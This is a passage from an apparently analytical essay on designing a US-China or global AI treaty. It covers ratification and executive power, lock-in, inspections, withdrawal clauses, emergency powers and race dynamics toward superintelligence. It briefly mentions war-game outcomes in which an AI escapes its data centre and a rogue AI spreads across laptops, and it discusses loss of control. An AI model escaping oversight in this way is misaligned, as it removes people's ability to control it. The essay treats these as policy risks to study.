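| Non-binding deal | None | Not counted | 2015 Iran nuclear deal |

The 88.3% figure overstates Congress's involvement. It covers every agreement that rested at least partly on a law, and Congress had often passed that law years earlier, in general terms, without seeing the agreement. Such agreements continued to outnumber treaties, with Oona Hathaway counting 2,744 congressional-executive agreements and 375 treaties from 1980 to 2000.

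A full AI treaty would probably need more from Congress. Federal law bars the president from accepting militarily significant limits on American armaments without a Senate-approved treaty or an act of Congress, though lawyers could argue about whether AI chips count as armaments. Many treaties also have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Prison sentences for illegal AI training would need such a law.

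A president could still do a lot alone. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Another president could promise China similar rules, call the promise non-binding, and impose the rules under existing laws. Since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the texts of important non-binding deals, but deals made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt. Those agencies are the most likely to handle a secret arrangement on AI.

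Deals that bypass Congress are also the easiest to abandon. Trump left the Iran deal in 2018 and revoked Biden's reporting order in January 2025. But presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved. George W. Bush left a treaty on missile defence in 2002, and Trump left one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a vote in Congress. So a deal may not last, but presidents may go on deciding alone which deals to make and which to drop. Congress can prevent this. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without either an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

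Congress can give a president power more easily than it can take it back. A simple majority in each house can pass a law letting the president license AI training, but the president can veto a repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell short of two-thirds.

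### How temporary arrangements last

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was meant to operate only until countries set up an International Trade Organization. President Truman joined the agreement by executive agreement. In 1950 he gave up trying to get the organization through Congress. Countries applied the agreement "provisionally" for 47 years, and for part of that time Congress wrote into trade laws that it neither approved nor disapproved of it. The World Trade Organization replaced the agreement in 1995, after both houses of Congress voted on the new arrangement.

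Vetoes over amendments make change even harder. In 1945 five countries received permanent seats on the UN Security Council and the power to veto its decisions. Smaller countries objected, and the UN Charter required the General Assembly to consider calling a conference to review the arrangement if none had met within ten years. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one at a suitable time, but the conference never took place. Members enlarged the council from 11 to 15 in 1965, but all five vetoes remain because changing the Charter requires the consent of all five countries.

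Founders may also change the rules to protect their position. Amending the International Monetary Fund's rules takes 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block amendments alone. In 1978, when the American share was falling towards 20%, members raised the threshold from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto.

#### The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

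The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required its members to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995, with more than 170 countries taking part, they made it permanent without a vote.

Countries without nuclear weapons got several promises in return, including a stronger review process, a treaty banning nuclear tests, and efforts to rid the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force. Members planned a conference on the Middle East for 2012, but it did not take place. The United States and Russia dismantled many warheads, but the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer pressure them by threatening to let the treaty lapse. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their special status, and each can veto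 amendments.

National legislatures did not have to approve the extension because they had accepted the procedure when they ratified the original treaty. The US Senate consented to it in 1969, and 26 years later delegates chosen by governments made the limited commitment permanent.

This shows that an expiry date gives legislatures little protection if executives can remove it themselves. The extension was not necessarily a mistake, since most members apparently preferred a permanent treaty to the risk of losing it.

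#### Who has to agree before a treaty ends

Suppose two governments review an AI treaty after ten years, and each has an independent 40% chance of wanting to end it. If both must agree to end it, the chance that it ends is 0.4², or 16%. If both must agree to renew it, that chance rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64%, even though neither government is more likely to want it to end.

MIRI's draft is closer to the 16% case, because it has no end date and its council acts by consensus. The draft's strict withdrawal conditions are meant to stop a country from leaving to build superintelligence, but they would also stop a newly elected legislature from withdrawing to change AI policy.

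A permanent agency also gains defenders. Its employees want to keep their jobs, contractors want to keep selling it equipment, and governments want to keep the senior posts their citizens hold. Many international bodies fail anyway. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 had ended. In a 2018 study of economic organisations, Julia Gray classed about 52% as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which still existed but made little progress towards their goals.

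An AI agency that stayed open after it had stopped reducing the danger from AI might be worse than one that closed, because officials could still use its chip registers and permits.

### If AI keeps the institution running

Institutions often change because the people in them change. Leaders die, new staff interpret the rules differently, and officials or soldiers stop obeying. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. An institution could store a detailed record of its founders' aims, use AI systems to carry them out, and compare copies of those systems to correct errors. They argued that such an institution could last for millions of years if it had the backing of most of the world's economic and military power.

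A much smaller increase in durability would also matter. An arrangement with a 2% chance of ending each year has an even chance of lasting 34 years. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the arrangement would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years.

The argument assumes AI that reliably does what its designers intend, which nobody yet knows how to build. MIRI's ban would stop people from building much more capable AI, so its council could not use such systems to make its power permanent while the ban held. The risk is greater under Plan A, which would eventually give aligned AIs the final say over some decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Whoever wrote the AIs' instructions would also be deciding for later governments. If a few negotiators wrote them in private, later parliaments might have no human officials to persuade or replace on those decisions.

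Faster progress might also make institutions obsolete sooner, because rules written for older kinds of AI might not cover new ones. But it would make any fixed period more important. If ten years of technical change took place in one year, a council that served for only five years could make most of the important decisions.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The talks between Washington and Beijing are far from a treaty, and executives have run them from the start. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first dialogue as part of a round of trade talks in the United States. During Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Wu's *China and the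 US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

The White House called the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define "incident". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said at the time that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

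The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to use the November talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. A week after he said this, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel, what would justify an alert, or what either government should do after receiving one.

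Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI there, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main AI result Bessent described afterwards was an understanding on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These rules differ, because a drone that chose a minor target by itself would break the first but perhaps not the second.

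*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's account also left the questions about the incident channel open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The Shenzhen understanding had a precedent. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress put a policy on human control of nuclear weapons into its annual defence law. That gave American legislators a text they could debate and amend, unlike a spoken understanding between presidents.

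None of the steps in September and November 2026 needed a vote in Congress or the National People's Congress, and the reports mention no votes. This is normal for a crisis channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 through a memorandum, without the Senate's consent. A hotline does not restrict what citizens can do. Legislators would have much more reason to object if officials used the same dialogue to settle training limits or exchange registers of private companies' chips.

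### Ways to involve more people

#### A convention when AI takes off

William MacAskill has sketched a plan for an international convention at the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, investment and economic data, would decide when AI had crossed an agreed threshold. The United States would have promised in advance to pause frontier development at that point and host a month-long convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and avoided aggressive acts, such as stealing AI models. The delegates would draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and ways to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

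Delegates who met then would understand the technology better than negotiators do now, and could use more capable AI. More leaders would also take the danger seriously. A declared starting point would give politicians and campaigners a definite moment to act, which gradual progress does not. MacAskill thinks the United States could spare a month if its lead were clearly longer than that, and that the convention could run longer if delegates needed more time.

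But a month is very little time for legislatures. Delegates in San Francisco needed two months to finish the UN Charter in 1945, even though the major powers had already prepared a draft. The US Senate took another month to approve it. If AI development resumed when the convention ended, legislators would have to accept the convention's treaties quickly or let AI advance without the treaties in force. Legislators could have more influence if they chose some of the delegates and debated the main questions in advance.

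MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions, so the plan would involve other countries without giving them much power. The plan could also fail on timing, since an intelligence explosion that lasted only days would be over before the delegates met, and the panel might declare an explosion that never happened. A reader of the proposal pointed out that some governments might make generous promises because they did not expect to have to keep them.

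#### Arrangements that call themselves interim

A treaty could instead be explicitly interim and set a date for negotiating its replacement. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill uses as a model for a joint AI project, began this way in 1964. The American company Comsat started with about 61% of the shares and votes. Governments had hoped to have permanent rules in force by 1970, but it took them until 1973. The new rules limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the governing board, which ended Comsat's majority.

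This is encouraging, but the United States needed other countries to use the satellites and help pay for them. A government with a large lead in AI might need its partners much less, so a promise to share power later would be harder to enforce.

Legislatures can put expiry dates in their own laws too. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry dates made Congress debate the powers again, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date in an AI treaty would work better if legislators also had an independent report on whether the restrictions were still useful.

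#### A global citizens' assembly

A different proposal would take some decisions away from governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang's argument starts from a game called the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone would rather have the stag, and a hunter chases a hare only out of fear that someone else will do so first. They think rival companies and governments would likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a race if they trusted one another to slow down.

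Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a government, racing is worth 6, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. The government should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. To raise that confidence, Landemore wants verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who use the companies' own safety thresholds, would not reassure a rival government. But if a government valued winning the race more than a shared slowdown, no witness could persuade it to slow down.

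Citizens' assemblies have influenced national policy when politicians let them. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and in 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without a filter", but his government weakened or dropped several of them.

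A global assembly would have no parliament to turn its recommendations into law. One with 100 members met online in 2021 and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, but governments were free to ignore it. An AI assembly of that size, drawn in proportion to population, would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. The US government would be unlikely to let it set binding limits on American companies. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to contradict their governments. An assembly might be more useful for publicly reviewing a treaty, for example by recommending whether to renew it, than for running one.

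#### Other legal routes

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that urgent international legal efforts are needed in response to technology leaders' warnings about AI. But faster legal routes tend to involve legislatures less. The UN Security Council can bind every member country without waiting for ratification. In 2004, its fifteen members required all countries to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. National parliaments had to write those laws but could not vote on whether to accept the obligation. The United States or China could veto a similar resolution on AI.

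A framework convention is slower because countries first agree on general aims and procedures, then add detailed agreements called protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for AI, starting with a protocol on public safety that a core group of countries could adopt before others joined. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation. Higher-risk systems would need licences, very high-risk work could take place only in a joint laboratory, and countries would prohibit extremely dangerous systems until adequate safeguards existed.

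Separate protocols could give legislatures several chances to vote, but executives may find ways to avoid those votes. The US Senate approved the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, and its Foreign Relations Committee said that any later binding emissions targets should also go to the Senate. In 2015 American negotiators made sure the Paris Agreement used "should", not "shall", for rich countries' economy-wide targets, which let President Obama join without a new Senate vote. The agreement took effect quickly, but President Trump was able to take the United States out of it twice.

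### What executives would decide without a treaty

Executives already make many of the important decisions about AI, so a treaty would not take those decisions away from legislatures. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that a few people in a handful of AI companies are also making choices that could affect everyone.

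Ratification can give legislators influence over these decisions that they would otherwise lack. In November 2009, European governments signed an interim agreement giving American investigators access to bank transfer data. They signed it one day before the European Parliament gained more power over such agreements. Parliament rejected the deal the following February by 378 votes to 196, then accepted a version with more safeguards that July.

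The US Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. One required inspectors to get a warrant if the owner of a site refused to let them in. Senators could demand similar protection for AI companies and their users, and a law carrying out an AI treaty could let courts review refused permits.

This reply is convincing for a treaty with a public text, a real vote and a detailed domestic law, but it doesn't help much with a secret understanding that a president carries out under old emergency powers. A single vote at the beginning also doesn't give a legislature lasting control. Under MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese representatives could later amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves. The Senate could refuse its consent unless the president promised to bring major amendments back for a vote. If the treaty had an expiry date, the Senate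 could demand the same promise for any extension, so that officials could not make the treaty permanent by themselves, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

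## How a remedy for one harm can worsen another

Adding inspectors to a treaty could help prevent false confidence, but inspectors who can search anywhere also give governments more access to private activity. If the treaty has an expiry date to prevent permanent rule by executives, everyone knows when the race will restart. Negotiators of earlier treaties faced most of these choices, usually over weapons with little civilian value.

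### Inspections at short notice

Under the rules reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection, a search of any site in another member's territory where it suspects a breach. The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. The inspection goes ahead unless the convention's 41-member council votes within 12 hours to block the request as frivolous or abusive. Blocking it takes three-quarters of all council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.

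The accused government can still protect its secrets. The same website's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives it up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit the inspectors to a sample of buildings they choose. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it concealed was innocent. It can also consider its constitutional limits on searches.

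Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) work under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. They may request only the information they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Their secrecy agreements last for five years after they leave the job.

These rules protect companies from foreign inspectors more than from their own governments. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives the energy department, DESNZ, powers over private firms so that it can carry out the country's commitments to other countries under the convention. Most of the industrial sites that Britain declares are eligible for inspection.

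An AI inspectorate could copy the secrecy agreements, but it would have trouble copying the rules on access. Inspectors at a chemical plant can take samples with the computers switched off, but inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computers themselves. Five days is also a long time to hide evidence when a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let inspectors search people leaving a site. MIRI's draft does, and it requires access within 24 hours. These powers may be necessary to catch someone carrying a model out, but they would also let foreign officials search every cleaner and technician.

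Scher and colleagues' draft also limits these powers. Both council members must approve each challenge inspection, any one country can face at most 20 a year, and the inspected government can reject individual inspectors. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits. This would protect real military secrets, but a government with a covert AI project would probably put it in such a site.

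Governments may also leave a strong inspection right unused, in which case it can reassure the public without catching anyone. A week after a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. No member had ever requested one, although the convention had by then been in force for more than twenty years.

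### Expiry and withdrawal

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date, but a member can leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The AI treaty drafts use similar wording but require longer notice. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes six months, and MIRI proposes twelve.

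A notice period helps only if the departing government obeys the treaty's rules until it leaves, and a government willing to cheat would have little reason to give notice first. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could perform 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's limit for new training, in under six hours. In 90 days it could perform about 385 times that many.

MIRI's proposal would therefore make departing countries give up their large chip clusters. Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft likewise requires departing countries to help inspectors certify that those countries will be unable to build dangerous AI after they leave. These conditions make a sudden breakdown of the treaty less likely, but they would also make it harder for a new parliament to withdraw its country because the inspectors had become oppressive.

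An expiry date would make it easier for that parliament to leave the treaty. The 2010 New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in 2021, two days before it was due to expire. It ended in February 2026.

An AI treaty with a fixed end would let companies order chips, hire researchers and prepare training runs for the day after it expired. Any overhang would become available to everyone at once. In the final months, a government that suspected its rival of starting early would have more reason to start early itself.

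Drafters could soften this by having the limits rise gradually after the treaty ends. If the training limit rose tenfold a year, it would take three years to go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. But inspectors would have to stay for those three years, so a legislature that had voted to end the treaty would still be bound by much of it.

### Broad and narrow definitions

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that somebody means to use as a weapon, even if the chemical is not on the treaty's lists. Chlorine, which is unlisted, is legal for treating water but illegal in a bomb. The convention's text, as published by India's treaty authority, NACWC, exempts industrial, agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful purposes. The heaviest duties apply to chemicals on three lists, which WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) summarises for student delegates. The first list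 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use.

An AI treaty cannot rely on purpose in the same way. Researchers who discover a cheaper way to train models usually mean no harm, and MIRI fears that superintelligence would be deadly whatever its makers intended. Its draft therefore restricts research based on what it could lead to, which is much harder for an official to judge. Scher and colleagues concede that even their definition of AI may be too broad, and say it needs refining to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers.

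Miotti's definition is even broader and would cover almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations. The training limits in his draft would not affect most of this software. But the draft also bans "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems" without saying how to identify them, so officials could decide which systems count.

Numerical limits are clearer, but they become outdated. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that proposed thresholds for regulating training ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. They cite a suggestion that officials revise such limits every couple of months. Frequent revision would close gaps quickly, but it would make it hard for laboratories to plan a year's work.

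Drafters must also decide whether developers have to prove a model is safe or officials have to prove it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for tests that would convince policymakers a model was dangerous enough to justify a pause, and another that would make developers provide evidence of safety. Britain's AI Security Institute has said current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so officials could block harmless models indefinitely if developers had to prove safety. If the burden fell on officials instead, some dangerous models would get through.

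### Emergency powers

The International Health Regulations let the Director-General of the World Health Organization declare an international emergency and issue temporary recommendations. The Director-General must consult a committee of experts but can overrule it, and did so in July 2022 by declaring an emergency over mpox that most of the committee had opposed. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The Covid emergency lasted from January 2020 to May 2023.

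MIRI's Director-General would have more power but a shorter time limit. An emergency change to the training limits would bind countries instead of advising them, but it would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it. Under *Article III* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the larger council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority vote. Neither draft would stop the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31. In MIRI's version, the United States or China could veto the repeat, but legislators, courts and the people affected would have no say. A drafter could require new evidence and a council vote before any repeat, though that might leave a gap in protection while the council debated.

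Miotti would have each government write a plan for halting a dangerous training run and test it regularly. These drills would reveal faults before a real emergency, but they would also give every government a rehearsed way to shut down AI companies. Scholefield and colleagues would give the power to pause development to an international network of AI safety institutes. A single leader would find it harder to control several institutes than one, but the institutes might need time to agree on a pause while a dangerous training run continued.

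### The size of the council

A council with more members is harder to capture. Under MIRI's draft, one vote can block an inspection, while under the book website's draft a government would need eight of the fifteen. But that council needs two-thirds of its members present, so six could more easily block any decision by staying away. The drafters say on the book's website that they are not well versed in international law, and the attendance rule would be simple to fix. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government trying to stop a challenge inspection has to persuade 31 others.

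Large councils are usually slower, but the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this delay for inspections by letting them proceed unless the council objects. However, this allows a single hostile member to start one. If the council finds that a member abused the right, it can consider charging them for the inspection. The charge might not deter a government hoping to steal an AI company's methods, which could be worth far more than the inspection costs. The no-objection rule also would not help a large council choose a new training limit, because someone would have to propose a figure and win votes for it.

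| Drafting choice | Harm it reduces | Harm it can worsen | Existing clause | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect anywhere at short notice | False confidence | Repression, stolen secrets | Chemical Weapons Convention: 31 of 41 votes needed to stop it | MIRI: both members must agree. Book website: majority |
| Protect confidential information | Repression, stolen secrets | False confidence | Chemical Weapons Convention: covered equipment, computers logged off | MIRI: fewer visits to sensitive sites |
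| Set an expiry date | Lock-in | Renewed race | New START: ten years, one extension | No fixed end date |
| Make leaving difficult | Sudden breakdown | Lock-in | Chemical Weapons Convention: 90 days' notice | Miotti: six months. MIRI: twelve months and loss of large chip clusters |
| Define the ban broadly | Evasion | Suppressed science, selective prosecution | Chemical Weapons Convention: any toxic chemical meant as a weapon | MIRI: research that materially advances toward superintelligence |
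| Allow emergency orders | Sudden danger | Rule by executives | Health regulations: renewable three-month advice | MIRI: binding changes for thirty days |
| Add council members | Capture | Slow decisions, leaks | Chemical Weapons Convention: 41 members | MIRI: two. Book website: fifteen |

### A research ban in two forms

Suppose a treaty requires every country to restrict AI research by law, and the drafters are choosing between two invented clauses:

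- **Broad:** Nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish research that could make AI systems more capable.
- **Narrow:** Nobody may use more than 10²² operations a year to test new training methods for general-purpose AI without a licence.

A university laboratory wants to train a cancer-detection model on fewer scans, using a method that might also help chatbots learn from less text. Under the broad clause, the university's lawyers would probably stop the project once they noticed the connection. The narrow clause would not cover a model that only reads scans, so the laboratory could finish and publish its work. Somebody might later use the method to train a powerful general-purpose model on a small, hidden cluster. The narrow clause would then have helped cancer patients but made the treaty harder to enforce.

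A covert state project would ignore either clause, so the important difference is how soon other governments could prove a breach. A defector's evidence that fifty teams were looking for better training methods would be enough to prove a breach of the broad clause. Under the narrow clause, investigators would have to show that the teams had run large tests. The state could also give each team 9 × 10²¹ operations and insist that the fifty projects were separate, though together they would use 4.5 × 10²³, or 45 times the limit. The drafters could close this gap by applying the limit to the combined computing of all teams with the same funder or manager.

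Suppose an interior minister wants to silence a university institute that uses AI to investigate police abuses. Almost any AI research could make some system more capable, so the broad clause would give the police a pretext to seize the institute's computers and find its sources. Even if a court dismissed the case two years later, the minister would already have the files. Under the narrow clause, the institute could use its computing records to show that it had stayed below the limit. But the minister could use the rule for adding up computing as another pretext, by claiming that the institute shared a funder with ten others and demanding records from all of them.

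One compromise would require researchers to notify the treaty agency if their work might improve general-purpose AI, but make only large unlicensed tests a crime. Inspectors would get an earlier warning, and the cancer laboratory could continue its work. However, the agency would hold a register of people and ideas that a minister or a foreign spy would want to see. Keeping the register from the interior ministry and deleting old entries would help, but deletion might remove evidence of a covert project that had developed slowly.

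### Terms that reduce several harms

The treaty could require inspectors to publish what they found and how much access they had. After a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, every member government receives a report that assesses the inspected country's cooperation. The public normally gets only general information unless that country consents to more. If an AI inspectorate published its assessments and how often it failed in trials, people would know how far to trust a clean report, and journalists could see whether inspectors kept returning to the government's critics. But cheats would learn where inspections were weak, and some governments might cooperate less. Publishing a few months late would give inspectors time to fix weaknesses, but the public would have older information.

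Legislators could also vote regularly on whether to renew the treaty, which would limit lock-in and give them opportunities to demand evidence from the executive. But each vote could also end the treaty. If each renewal had an independent 90% chance of passing, the treaty would have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving 20 years of votes held every five years, or 81% if they were held every ten. Raising the limits gradually after a failed vote would make the failure less dangerous. China might still object that only the American vote was uncertain, which would give Washington an extra way out.

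An independent appeal would protect researchers and companies against both mistakes and political favouritism. Under MIRI's draft, only governments can use the dispute procedure, so a scientist would need a government's support to challenge a refusal through it. The UN Security Council has a better procedure for its list of people linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, whose assets governments must freeze. Since 2011, when an independent ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Security Council. An AI treaty could similarly cancel a permit refusal when an independent reviewer recommended it, unless the treaty's council unanimously upheld the refusal.

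Appeals would also let some dangerous work through. Suppose every project that officials stopped in the earlier example appeals, 495 harmless and 95 dangerous, and the appeal body judges 90% of each kind correctly. It would release about 445 harmless projects and about 10 dangerous ones. Inspectors could watch the released projects closely, but that would leave them less time to look for hidden projects.

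## Weighing the treaty against having none

A treaty that weakens privacy, delays medicines and strengthens presidents can still be worth signing if the world would be in more danger without it. People arguing about treaties often skip that comparison. Critics may compare a badly run treaty with smooth technical progress, while supporters may compare a well-run treaty with an all-out race. A government deciding whether to sign can't be sure of any of these outcomes.

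### What would probably happen without it

Without a treaty, several futures are possible, some much more dangerous than others. Kokotajlo described three to 80,000 Hours. In the first, companies automate their research as fast as they can, and the government helps them because it wants to beat China. In the second, the United States regulates its companies but slows them by no more than a few months, so that it stays ahead. In the third, the United States also sabotages Chinese projects to gain more time.

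The baseline also includes restraints such as export controls on chips, the pledge that six companies signed in September and the planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing. A treaty's safety benefit is only what it adds to these.

Refusing a treaty now could easily mean getting a worse, hurried one later. Governments that wrote a treaty in a few days would have little time for privacy rules, appeals or a vote in the legislature. In the war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, players acting as presidents often let AI development get out of hand, then cooperated to shut everything down after a shock, such as an AI escaping from its data centre. They usually acted too late. About four of the roughly 100 games ended with most data centres switched off, a small secret project still running and a rogue AI moving between people's laptops. The games are only weak evidence of what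 real presidents would do.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions that make some Americans want to race to build superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

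An AI race between the United States and China could start a war, because a country that expected its rival's AI to defeat its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid that risk only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the American project had got, or thought it could win. If China did not understand the stakes, there would be no race. Hiding the project would be very hard, since satellites can photograph data centres. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Protecting the American models from theft would not remove the risk of war, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not steal them.

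A race would also make it harder to control the AI. A superintelligence would have to improve very suddenly to overpower every army and every other AI system, because rivals could catch up with gradual progress or interfere with it. Sudden progress would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the AI.

Even a country that won the race and kept control of its AI might lose its democracy. If an AI could defeat China's armed forces, the few people who commanded it could also defeat their opponents at home.

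Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only out of distrust, as in the stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that holds back gets nothing. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should do the same when

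10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspectors could be far from perfect and still give each side that much confidence.

The low threshold depends on the payoffs, which Katzke and Futerman chose only to illustrate. If racing alone were worth 9, each government would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth 10 or more, holding back would never be the better choice. A government that expected to control its superintelligence might well value victory that highly.

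Another of their examples shows what a treaty would have to achieve. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they should build their own. A treaty would change their minds only if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

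The argument depends on its two assumptions, so it cannot establish how dangerous the baseline is. If superintelligence arrived gradually and gave nobody a decisive advantage, governments would have less reason to race, and racing would be less dangerous. Leaders may also see the military advantage but not the risk of losing control. They would then lack the fear that, in Katzke and Futerman's account, could hold an agreement together with little enforcement.

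Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Telling them apart is harder when companies build their most advanced models to sell to ordinary customers, as they do now.

### Whether there is a race to stop

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race carries three risks: the United States could lose to China, the competition could lead to war, or humans could lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a country would attack its rival's project, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither country is likely to bomb a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence.

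They worry more about miscalculation. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it was the stronger one. A country falling behind might also let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. And because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, a race would add to the existing danger of a war over the island.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They trace most of the talk of a race to American companies and officials, and point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. If they are right, the world without a treaty is safer than an all-out race, at least for now, and the case for an urgent ban is weaker. But China might start racing if American leaders keep insisting that it already is.

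Their argument against racing is not an argument for a global AI treaty. They question whether anyone could verify a worldwide moratorium, and they expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. They have more hope for joint safety research, or for research that one country does alone and gives away. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. The United States shared safety technology in a similar way during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

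Sharing safety research needs no chip registers or inspectors, so it avoids most of the harms of a treaty. But it would help only if researchers solved the safety problem before somebody built a superintelligence, and if companies in a hurry were willing to use a safer method that was slower or more expensive.

### What critics would do instead

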